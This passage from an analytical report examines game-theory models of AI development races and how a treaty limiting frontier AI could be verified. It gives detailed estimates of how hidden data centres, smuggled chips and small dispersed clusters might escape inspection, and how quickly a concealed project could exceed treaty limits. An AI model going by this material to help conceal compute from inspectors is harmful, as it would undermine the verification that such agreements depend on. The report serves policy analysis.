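|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | 0 | 1.4 |
| Follower with a 12% chance of winning | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two equal rivals are in a trust dilemma when the harm from a disaster is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. When one side is ahead, the follower is harder to restrain. If the harm is 2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, but the follower races because cutting corners gives it its only good chance of winning.

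The bleakest result comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states decide whether to deploy AGI first, and the winner takes everything. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it isn't, both states lose 1,000. A state that deploys first can expect

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130.

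If a state waits and its rival deploys an equally risky system, it can expect −200. It does better by deploying, even though both states would prefer that nobody did. If the loss from disaster were 10,000, the state could expect −1,930 from deploying and −2,000 from waiting. Deploying would still be better by 70 points, because the expected loss from disaster is the same either way once the rival deploys. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases like this, in which states deploy although they expect to lose by it.

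The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If the payoff is 0 when neither state deploys, a state in the first example should wait whenever it puts the chance of its rival deploying below 65 per cent. If disaster means a loss of 10,000, that threshold rises to 96.5 per cent. A worse disaster therefore encourages restraint as long as the rival might also hold back. Tan acknowledges that the RAND model covers the choice before a race begins, whereas this model starts with the race already under way.

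A state has more reason to deploy first if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its system is 80 per cent safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, waiting is worth −300 in the first example, so deploying first is better by 170 points instead of 70. When disaster is worth −10,000, the difference is 1,070 points. If both states think this way, the one that fears disaster more has the stronger reason to deploy first.

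Similar incentives appear in models of competing companies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. But a firm that can credibly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too.

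*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes that this takes 18 months at racing speed, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. At the pace that would be best for the three companies together, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If only one company adopts that pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and the risk falls much less.

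Gan attributes about 65 per cent of the difference in risk to competition for the prize, and the rest to each company ignoring the danger it creates for the others. If the chance of catastrophe at racing speed is 25 per cent, competition accounts for 44 per cent of the difference. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and don't estimate the actual danger. They suggest that fear of disaster would restrain companies much more if none of them could get ahead. In the model, no company can get ahead when they all publish their discoveries immediately, and they then slow to the common pace.

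### Keeping pace with safety

Most of these models let each side decide only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other.

1. Each firm develops its technology at any speed from zero to a fixed maximum.
2. A safety threshold, which represents progress in AI safety research and in society's preparations, advances at a constant speed below that maximum.
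3. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, disaster can strike at any time. The rate at which it tends to strike, called the hazard, can grow as the firm gets further ahead of safety.
4. Until a disaster ends both firms' profits, each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's.

The firms can race, developing at full speed whatever happens, or they can pace themselves. If they pace themselves, a leader close to the threshold may wait for its rival to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does.

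Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 20 per cent a year, and its rival's progress lowers that profit by 10 per cent. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed and that the hazard is constant above the threshold. The model then has three regions.

| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| 5% to 10% a year | Either racing or pacing |
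| Above 10% a year | Only pacing |

The firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both race and by 5 per cent when both keep pace with safety. A hazard below 5 per cent is too small to justify giving up that extra growth, even if each firm could trust the other.

A firm that halves its speed while its rival keeps racing gives up 10 percentage points of growth. A leader will still halve its speed if the hazard is above 10 per cent, because there is no danger until the rival catches up and passes the threshold. When the hazard is between the two limits, each firm does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is racing or holding back.

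A yearly risk too small to stop the race can still accumulate into a very large one. If the hazard is 4 per cent a year, the firms keep racing indefinitely, and the chance of disaster within 20 years is 55 per cent.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because firms give up less by waiting for it. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of full speed, the limits would fall from 5 and 10 per cent to 2 and 4 per cent. Restraint also needs to start early. Once firms are far enough beyond the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of danger and lost growth, so they do better to keep racing.

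In the middle region, the firms can also enforce restraint with a version of the grim trigger, threatening to race forever after any breach. This threat is credible because a firm whose rival cheats is still in business and able to race.

### Why hidden progress weakens restraint

AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during the lag, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then races.

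The firms cannot sustain restraint at any lag when the hazard is low, but they can at every lag when it is high. At hazard levels in between, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. The table continues the example, with a discount rate of 12 per cent a year.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which restraint lasts |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 5.5% a year | 1.5 years |
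| 6% a year | 3 years |
| 8% a year | 11 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any |

These lags are long because progress in the example brings money slowly. If every rate were ten times as high, each lag would be a tenth as long, so a hazard of 60 per cent a year would allow a lag of less than four months.

The reward for cheating is also modest. A firm that races undetected for three years gains a lead equal to a year and a half of full-speed progress. Once its rival is racing too, this lead makes the firm's profit about 16 per cent higher than if the two were level. A decisive strategic advantage would bring far more, and the rival might never get to race.

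### Who stops first?

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) change two assumptions. A firm that stops developing can't start again, and only development creates danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. Each firm then keeps the profits from what it has already built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race will not go past a certain level of technology. At that level, a firm would rather stop than continue alone, even if its rival never advanced again. Either firm can therefore stop there, confident that the other will notice and stop too.

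A detection lag removes that confidence. The first firm to stop falls behind while its rival continues, and the danger lasts until the rival learns that the first has stopped. Each firm wants both to stop but would rather stop second. If detection takes too long, racing forever can be an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

If detection is fast enough, and under some conditions on how profits and danger develop, both firms always stop eventually. They overshoot the ceiling by an average amount of the same order as the lag. A firm that outlasts its rival gains only the extra profit it can earn during the lag, while every further moment of racing hurts both firms. When the lag is short, that profit is too small to justify a long wait.

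The firms may also doubt each other's good sense. Suppose each thinks there is some chance that the other is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop whatever happens. This chance is the level of trust, and the model has three regions:

- At low trust, both firms always race until disaster.
- At medium trust, two rational firms may stop together at once, but racing for ever is also an equilibrium.
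- At high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race for ever, and the chance shrinks rapidly as trust grows.

The next table uses the paper's numerical example. Racing in that example carries a 63 per cent chance of disaster in each period, which is why so little trust is enough.

| Average detection lag | Low trust is below | High trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 periods | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 periods | 8.7% | 17% |
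| 1.25 periods | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.5 periods | 7.9% | 7.9% |

Faster detection does not always help. At 10 per cent trust, the firms can stop together if the lag is 2 periods, but not if it is 1.25. With a shorter lag, each firm loses less by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and if both wait for confirmation, neither stops. Restraint becomes possible again when the lag falls to half a period, because a rational rival will then follow soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

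More trust helps at any of these lags. With a lag of 2 periods and 50 per cent trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4 per cent.

Better monitoring could therefore make an agreement less stable before making it more stable. This result assumes that a state that stops its programme cannot restart it. If it could restart, it would risk less by stopping first, but its promise to stop would also offer less assurance.

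### What if the winner could dominate for good?

In both models by Fudenberg and Koh, the leader earns more than its rival but never eliminates it, so the models test whether fear of disaster can restrain competitors who both survive. The other models come closer to representing permanent victory, but most of them leave out retaliation.

| Model | Can the winner dominate for good? | Can the other side respond to cheating? |
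|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Partly: the loser still gets something | Yes, until AGI arrives |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Yes, at one extreme | No, each state chooses once |
| Tan | Yes | No, the race has already begun |
| Gan | No, the prize is commercial | No, each company keeps a constant pace |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | No | Yes, at once or after a lag |
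| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | No | Yes, at once or after a lag |

The RAND model comes closest to combining the two, but in it one country always gets AGI first, even if both show restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also has a winner when both states pause. Restraint in these models only makes the race slower and safer, unlike a treaty banning superintelligence, under which nobody would win.

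In the RAND model, both countries also have the same view of the danger. If one government strongly feared losing control and the other thought the risk negligible, that fear would restrain only the first.

In a combined model, a period of secret development would increase both the chance of permanent victory and the risk of disaster. The rival could retaliate only if it found out in time. Fear of disaster would protect an agreement only if the risk grew at least as fast as the chance of winning.

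In the example at the start of this section, suppose dominance is worth 100 points a round and disaster leaves everyone with −100. If a bid for dominance has a 10 per cent chance of winning, a 7 per cent risk of disaster is enough to deter it. The risk needed rises to 32 per cent if the chance of winning is 50 per cent, and to 46 per cent if the chance is 90 per cent.

The risk might not rise this way. Much of the danger in a race comes from haste, but a state that cheats while its rival complies has less need to hurry. It could spend longer on safety and still finish first. In that case, the risk of disaster would deter an open race more than it would deter secret cheating on a treaty.

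*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests a reason to doubt this. Its safety threshold advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a firm that moves ahead of the threshold is in danger however careful it is. If safety depends on slow scientific progress that no single state can speed up, a patient cheat would face the same risk as everyone else and have to wait for the science. But if a state could solve the safety problem alone and in secret, the shared risk would give its rival much less protection.

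## Can verification raise the cost of cheating as fast as the prize grows?

Verification can keep pace with a growing prize if inspectors can keep adding checks that fail for different reasons, and if each side can still stop the other after catching it cheating. With advanced AI, the size of the prize may be a smaller problem than detection, because a hidden project is likely to need less computing power each year, leaving inspectors less to find.

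Inspectors have to discover a breakout, a rapid move from apparent compliance to a forbidden capability, early enough for a response to stop it.

### How much can inspectors afford to miss?

As before, let a very patient state get 3 points a round from the agreement, W from dominance and 1 after a failed bid. Cheating then breaks even at a success chance of 2/(W − 1). Suppose that a bid always fails if inspectors detect it and succeeds half the time if they don't. If they miss a fraction m of all cheating, a bid succeeds with probability m/2, so the agreement holds only if

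m ≤ 4/(W − 1).

The table also shows how many checks this takes if each one misses half of all cheating and the checks are independent, meaning that one check's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

| Value of dominance, W | Highest tolerable miss rate | Independent checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 2 |
| 100 | 4% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 8 |
| 1 million | 0.0004% | 18 |

Doubling the prize roughly halves the tolerable miss rate, and one more check halves the actual miss rate. Even an enormous prize therefore requires a fairly modest number of checks, as long as inspectors can keep finding independent ones.

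Verification may not keep up with the prize, because some schemes could escape every check. Suppose 2 per cent of possible schemes would, perhaps because the checks all look for large buildings and these schemes don't need one. The miss rate then can't fall below 2 per cent, and the agreement fails once dominance is worth more than 201 points. A cheat that knew about the blind spot would use it every time, so inspectors have reason to keep some of their methods secret.

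More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, a compliant state facing eight checks has a 34 per cent chance of setting off at least one. Waiting for two alarms before acting would cut the risk of acting against a compliant state to 6 per cent, but raise the miss rate from 0.4 to 3.5 per cent. Getting the miss rate back below 0.4 per cent would take 12 checks.

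Inspectors are also less likely to catch a faster project in time. Suppose a secret project takes 12 months, the other side needs three months to stop it, and inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding it in any month. They must find it within nine months, and the chance that they miss it in all nine is 0.7⁹, or 4 per cent, which is just low enough to deter cheating for a prize of 100. If the project takes only six months, they have three months to find it, and the chance that they miss it rises to 34 per cent.

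### What happens after detection?

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection won't deter a state unless the state expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) compared Iklé's argument with what had happened since.

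Iklé distinguished between restoring the military balance and punishing the cheat. Restoring the balance puts both sides where they would have been without an agreement, so a state loses nothing by trying to cheat. He summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punishment leaves the cheat worse off than if it had never signed, for instance because its rival abandons restraint and spends much more on arms.

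In the table above, a state gets 1 point once an agreement has collapsed, so that payoff represents a restored balance. If punishment lowered it to −10 and every failed bid were discovered, the tolerable miss rate would rise from 4 to 24 per cent for a prize of 100, and from 0.4 to 2.6 per cent for a prize of 1,000.

The response also has to be reliable. Suppose inspectors catch every attempt, but a cheat still has an even chance of success whenever the response fails. With a prize of 100, the response must work at least 96 per cent of the time. If inspectors miss 3 per cent of attempts, the response must work about 99 per cent of the time.

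Iklé doubted that governments would punish violations. The injured country might care more about other policies than about countering a violation that had already happened, and people around the world soon forget. He expected sanctions to have more effect on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. To deter both, a country had to show that it would spend more on defence and risk a more intense arms race.

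By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own procedures for handling violations. But Roberts found that governments still argued about evidence. Many American allies had lost confidence in US claims after the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Governments also took little interest in cheating that didn't threaten them. Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, as did East Asian states about Iraq's.

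A bid for world dominance would threaten everyone, so a coalition against it might form more easily, but the coalition would have to form much faster. Rivals can punish a state that has gained a few illegal missiles by spending more on their militaries for years, but that would be too late against a state that had already won. Governments could easily spend months arguing about the evidence, which might be no more than an unexplained demand for electricity or a gap in a register of chips.

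### Why cheating matters more near zero

The closest precedent is the debate over abolishing nuclear weapons. If two states have 1,000 warheads each, one that hides another 20 gains a 2 per cent advantage. The same 20 warheads give it a 20 per cent advantage if they have 100 each, and a monopoly if they have none.

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that states with secure retaliatory forces can tolerate imperfect inspection, because modest cheating wouldn't change the outcome of a war. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman similarly note that a state skilled in nuclear technology needs closer monitoring under a limit of zero weapons than under a limit of a hundred.

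In "A World Without Nuclear Weapons?" (2009), Schelling expected disarmed states to keep plans for rebuilding their bombs at short notice and for attacking their rivals' facilities. Any serious crisis could then start a race to rearm, and the first to finish could coerce or attack the others. In "The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament" (1998), Charles Glaser thought abolition would be safe only between states on such good terms that their nuclear weapons already posed little danger.

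Jonathan Schell made the case for abolishing nuclear weapons in *The Abolition* (1984). He argued that states' ability to rebuild their arsenals would deter cheating, because a state that revealed a secret arsenal would soon face other nuclear powers again.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the victim could still rebuild after an attack. A lead of several weeks might be decisive if the cheat could destroy the necessary factories with its first few bombs, but if the victim had dispersed and protected them, the cheat would gain only those weeks. An agreement can therefore tolerate more missed violations when each side has a reserve that its rival can't quickly destroy.

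### When inspections reveal too much

A state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating by opening its territory to inspectors, but states rarely do this, which suggests that arms control faces other obstacles. To explain why, Coe and Vaynman model a state that can secretly invest in arms and decides whether to admit inspectors. Its rival can offer it a better share of whatever they are disputing, or respond with an attack or an arms race.

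Suppose first that inspections reveal only whether a state is complying. Some level of inspection then always makes a deal possible, no matter how tempting cheating is or how slow the response would be. With perfect inspection, cheating starts the same arms race that would have happened without an agreement. Neither side is therefore worse off for signing, and both save the cost of arming as long as they comply.

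This result depends on the two sides being able to divide the prize. Under a treaty banning superintelligence, they would both give it up. If each side gets 3 points from the ban, and an open race offers each an even chance of winning 100 or ending with nothing, racing is worth 50 points on average. Even perfect inspection can't keep the two sides in the agreement then, because both would rather race. If the agreement shared the 100 points equally, each side would get the same 50 without the expense and danger of a race.

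Inspections also reveal things unrelated to compliance. An inspector who searches a military base for banned weapons may learn how to attack the base. Suppose a deal needs inspections that catch 90 per cent of cheating, but any inspections that catch more than 70 per cent would reveal enough to tempt the inspecting side to attack. No level of openness would then satisfy both sides.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three very different periods:

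- **Iraq after 1991.** Iraq obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.
- **Europe between the world wars.** France wanted inspections to make sure that Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared that inspections would expose its own military weaknesses. The most successful agreement covered large warships, which each country could count by spying.
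- **The Cold War.** Most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. The two sides accepted inspections in the few cases where they thought the security risk was small.

The risk of inspecting a site depends on what else is there. Verifying a ban on producing the material for bombs requires visits to a few large plants, whereas verifying a ban on turning that material into bombs could require visits to many military bases. Data centres often hold commercial secrets and may also be used for military work. Moving AI chips to sites with no other sensitive activity would make the chips safer to inspect.

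### Can inspectors tell what the technology is for?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares efforts to control 24 military technologies. It examines how easy it is to tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they will see many other secrets in the process if the technology is widely used.

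| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or restricted inspection |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. Inspectors might have to study the inner workings of an AI system to learn its purpose, and few governments would allow that. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with such technologies instead of who has them, but other states could then respond only after the damage was done, which would be too late if a rival had already secured permanent dominance.

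Their pessimism applies most clearly to a ban on military AI. A treaty could avoid much of the difficulty by banning all very large training runs, whatever their purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Inspectors would start by checking whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one, without needing to know who the model was for. But the data centres would still serve both companies and armed forces, so inspections would still risk exposing secrets.

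### How small an AI project could inspectors find?

Researchers usually measure AI computing power against the H100, an Nvidia chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how hard it would be to find hidden data centres of different sizes.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building |
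| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts but none below. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. If a state did try, they can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better than these public methods.

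Satellites, aircraft and electricity records all depend on a facility's size, so all three fail as projects shrink. Adding a fourth method that depends on size would do little to reduce the miss rate.

Counting chips is more independent, because it relies on records of production and sales. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so the parties to a treaty could track new ones from the factory. Existing chips are harder to find. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

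Past smuggling shows that this gap is serious. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, enough for six hidden clusters of 100,000. Chinese authorities would help enforce a treaty that China had signed, as they do not with the export controls, unless the Chinese government itself was cheating.

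A state would also need somewhere to run the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and notes that some naval reactors can generate that much, so a secret power supply may be possible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that underwater or otherwise well-hidden data centres, or training spread across many small sites, would be hard to find with its methods.

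Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) argue in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that power and cooling would be manageable underwater, but repairs would be very difficult. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected interruptions occurred about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Teague and colleagues think underground sites or disguised factories are more likely hiding places. Satellites would have their best chance of spotting an underwater project while ships were laying its cables and installing its capsules.

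Some assessments are much more optimistic. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a US-China agreement that delays superintelligence until 2040. In a summary of a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. They add that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

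This last claim assumes that open projects continue. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips is only about 0.5 per cent of the world's 20.2 million. If a stricter treaty had dismantled the rest, that cluster could be the most powerful AI computer in the world, much like a hidden bomb after nuclear abolition. But if millions of chips stay in service, a government could expel the inspectors and seize the ones on its territory.

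### How long would a breakout take?

Nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a superintelligence, so a breakout time for AI is much harder to estimate than one for a nuclear bomb. But one can calculate how long a hidden cluster would need to exceed a treaty's limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and the table is based on an average of half that rate.

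| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | Time to reach 10²⁷ calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 7.6 months |
| 1 million | 33 minutes | 23 days |

Scher and colleagues propose the lowest limit, 10²⁴ calculations, and would also ban groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and inspectors couldn't realistically find every group of that size. But each group would need years to reach even the lowest limit on its own. If dangerous AI takes 10²⁷ calculations, inspectors would have several years to find a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, but only months to find one of 100,000.

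To gain dominance, a cheating rival would have to run experiments as well as a training run, and then turn the new AI into military or economic power. These extra steps would give inspectors more time and more activity to notice.

Better algorithms shorten all of these times by reducing the computing needed for a given ability. Suppose they cut it to a third each year. A project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If the cheat could get the newest chips, its power demand would fall over the four years from 130 megawatts, about the output of a power station, to about a quarter of a megawatt, roughly what a supermarket uses. Inspectors would find a site that small harder to detect.

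A treaty could slow this by restricting research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in two leading models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Experiments that small are effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers would still need bigger clusters to test the most important ones. Scher guesses that making such research illegal would reduce the effort spent on it to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level.

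Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. It would also have to cover more than two countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

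### AI as inspector and accomplice

AI could make inspections more thorough and less intrusive. Scher suggests that an AI system could read all of a company's code and tell human inspectors only whether it had found banned research. This would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, since the inspectors would never see the code. But both sides would have to trust the system and be sure that nobody had tampered with it or tricked it.

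AI also makes cheating easier to hide because fewer people know about it. Suppose each person on a secret project has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year.

| People who know about the project | Chance that nobody exposes it within a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 10 | 90% |

For a project with 1,000 staff, whistleblowers alone would keep the miss rate tolerable for a prize of up to about 90,000 points. Whistleblowers would be almost no help for a project with ten people and thousands of AI agents. Rewards could make people more likely to report cheating. An American programme for reporting financial crime gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also points out that governments could monitor AI systems far more closely than they could lawfully monitor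 people, though they could only monitor the systems they knew about.

In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) argues against waiting to pause until AI can do most people's jobs. By then, continuing to develop AI will be more profitable, and research that once took a team of experts may need only one person with a good model. Dickens sees one major counterargument, that job losses could create much stronger public support for a pause.

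Verification would be hardest if an algorithm were so efficient that superintelligence needed only a small cluster. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one participant asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories so closely that both governments learned of such an algorithm. Each could then run it in secret, and neither could check whether the other had. The agreement would survive only if both governments were so afraid of losing control of the system that they left it switched off.

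## What arrangements besides verification could keep an agreement alive?

Rivals could make a bid for dominance less likely to succeed, make the agreement worth more to each side, move in smaller steps, or hand enforcement to an institution that neither of them controls. Most of these arrangements still depend on each side seeing what the other is doing in time to respond. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, but they had announced no joint limits on its development.

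In the earlier model, a very patient state that gets 3 points a round from the agreement, 100 from dominance and 1 after a failed bid for dominance breaks even when a bid has about a 2 per cent chance of success. An agreement becomes safer if the actual chance of success falls or the break-even chance rises.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the best-known threat of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project, and a state that expects this has less reason to try. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack power supplies and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

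The threat doesn't require a treaty or trust, but it could also back up a negotiated agreement, as in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison between sabotage and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. That makes sabotage a preventive attack, with the same danger of acting on poor information as other preventive attacks.

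A state also needs to know what would provoke its rivals. The same training run might produce a better commercial product or a step towards superintelligence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the threat of sabotage would not be stable, because states cannot see each other's progress clearly enough or be confident enough that sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the threat in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) and suggested focusing it on AI research that runs without people. But companies are automating their research gradually, so a state would have to decide how much automation should trigger sabotage and convince others that it would follow through.

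Timing and escalation make the choice harder. Suppose a state gets 1 point a round if its rival's bid fails, −20 if the rival dominates it, and −50 if sabotage starts a war. The table shows how likely the bid's success must be for sabotage to be the better choice.

| Effect of sabotage | Chance that it starts a war | Sabotage is worthwhile if the bid's chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the bid's chance | 10% | 44% |
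| Stops the project | 10% | 24% |
| Halves the bid's chance | 2% | 10% |
| Stops the project | 2% | 5% |

The cheat gains from any bid with more than a 2 per cent chance of success. Even in the last row, some bids are tempting to make but not worth sabotaging. The victim could wait to act until the project looked more dangerous, but if AI progress were fast, it might then have only weeks. A government that feared missing its chance might strike early, on weak evidence.

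Covert sabotage is also a poor way to send a warning. Large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so the victim might not notice an attack, or might blame a rival for an accident. Sabotage may also only delay the victim. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked perhaps a thousand of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran continued to enrich uranium.

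The threat of attack can also make verification harder. A state that expects attacks on its data centres has reason to bury, disperse and hide them, and it may refuse inspections that would give its rival a list of targets. If the leading state also has the best AI for cyber defence, the threat will be weakest against the state that most needs deterring.

### Keeping rivals close together

A bid for dominance is less likely to succeed if the other side is almost as advanced and can use its own AI to respond. Parity could also make the weaker side more willing to accept restraint. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a follower had to fear disaster much more than either of two equal rivals did before it would join a pause.

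States could stay level by sharing research, or by allowing the follower to buy chips while the leader slowed down. Either way, the leader would have to give up an advantage and would want something in return. Parity might not last, since one side could make a discovery that the other missed.

American policy goes in the other direction. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued in November 2026 that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Washington sees a lead as insurance against Chinese cheating, but in Beijing's view the same lead makes American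 cheating more likely to succeed.

### Bringing in third parties

Other countries could help the victim of a breach by cutting off the cheater's supplies, sharing intelligence or pooling their computing power. If a bid for decisive advantage would otherwise have a 10 per cent chance of success, a coalition that blocked four out of five such bids would cut the chance to 2 per cent, just low enough to deter cheating when the prize is 100. Outsiders can also give rivals a reason to preserve each other, as new competitors do in Wiseman's model of price wars.

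But each country would prefer that others paid for the sanctions. Some of the strongest sanctions are also slow. Refusing to sell chip-making machines limits how many chips a cheat can add, but doesn't affect those already running. A coalition might even split in the cheat's favour. If the cheat looked likely to win, it could offer smaller countries a place in the new order, and those that joined early might expect better terms than those that resisted.

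### Sharing the gains

Rivals can also be given more to gain from complying. If dominance is worth 100 points, guaranteeing a complying rival half of that prize raises the chance of winning dominance at which defecting breaks even from 2 to 49 per cent.

A state's confidence that it will receive its share matters as much as the size of the share. If it thinks it has an even chance of receiving its half and will otherwise get nothing, the agreement is worth 25 points to it and the break-even chance is 24 per cent. If it puts the chance of receiving its half at one in ten, the break-even chance falls to 4 per cent.

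A joint project could make the promise more believable, because each side would own part of the technology instead of relying on the other's generosity. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses the example of Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States led the consortium and initially owned about 61 per cent of it. Ownership later followed each country's use of the system, so the American share fell.

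Intelsat shows that a technological leader will sometimes give its partners a real stake. It is weaker evidence about rivals, because the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a competing organisation, and because no member could have gained world dominance by leaving and taking the satellites.

A joint AI project would be more tempting to seize, since the government hosting its data centres could send in troops. The partners might divide the equipment between countries, or encrypt the model so that it ran only with keys from both. Neither precaution would stop engineers from taking home what they had learned, so a state that left could start its own project from a more advanced position. A joint project can therefore increase both the value of complying and the chance that cheating succeeds. But each side's staff would work alongside the other's and may notice preparations to leave.

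### Starting small

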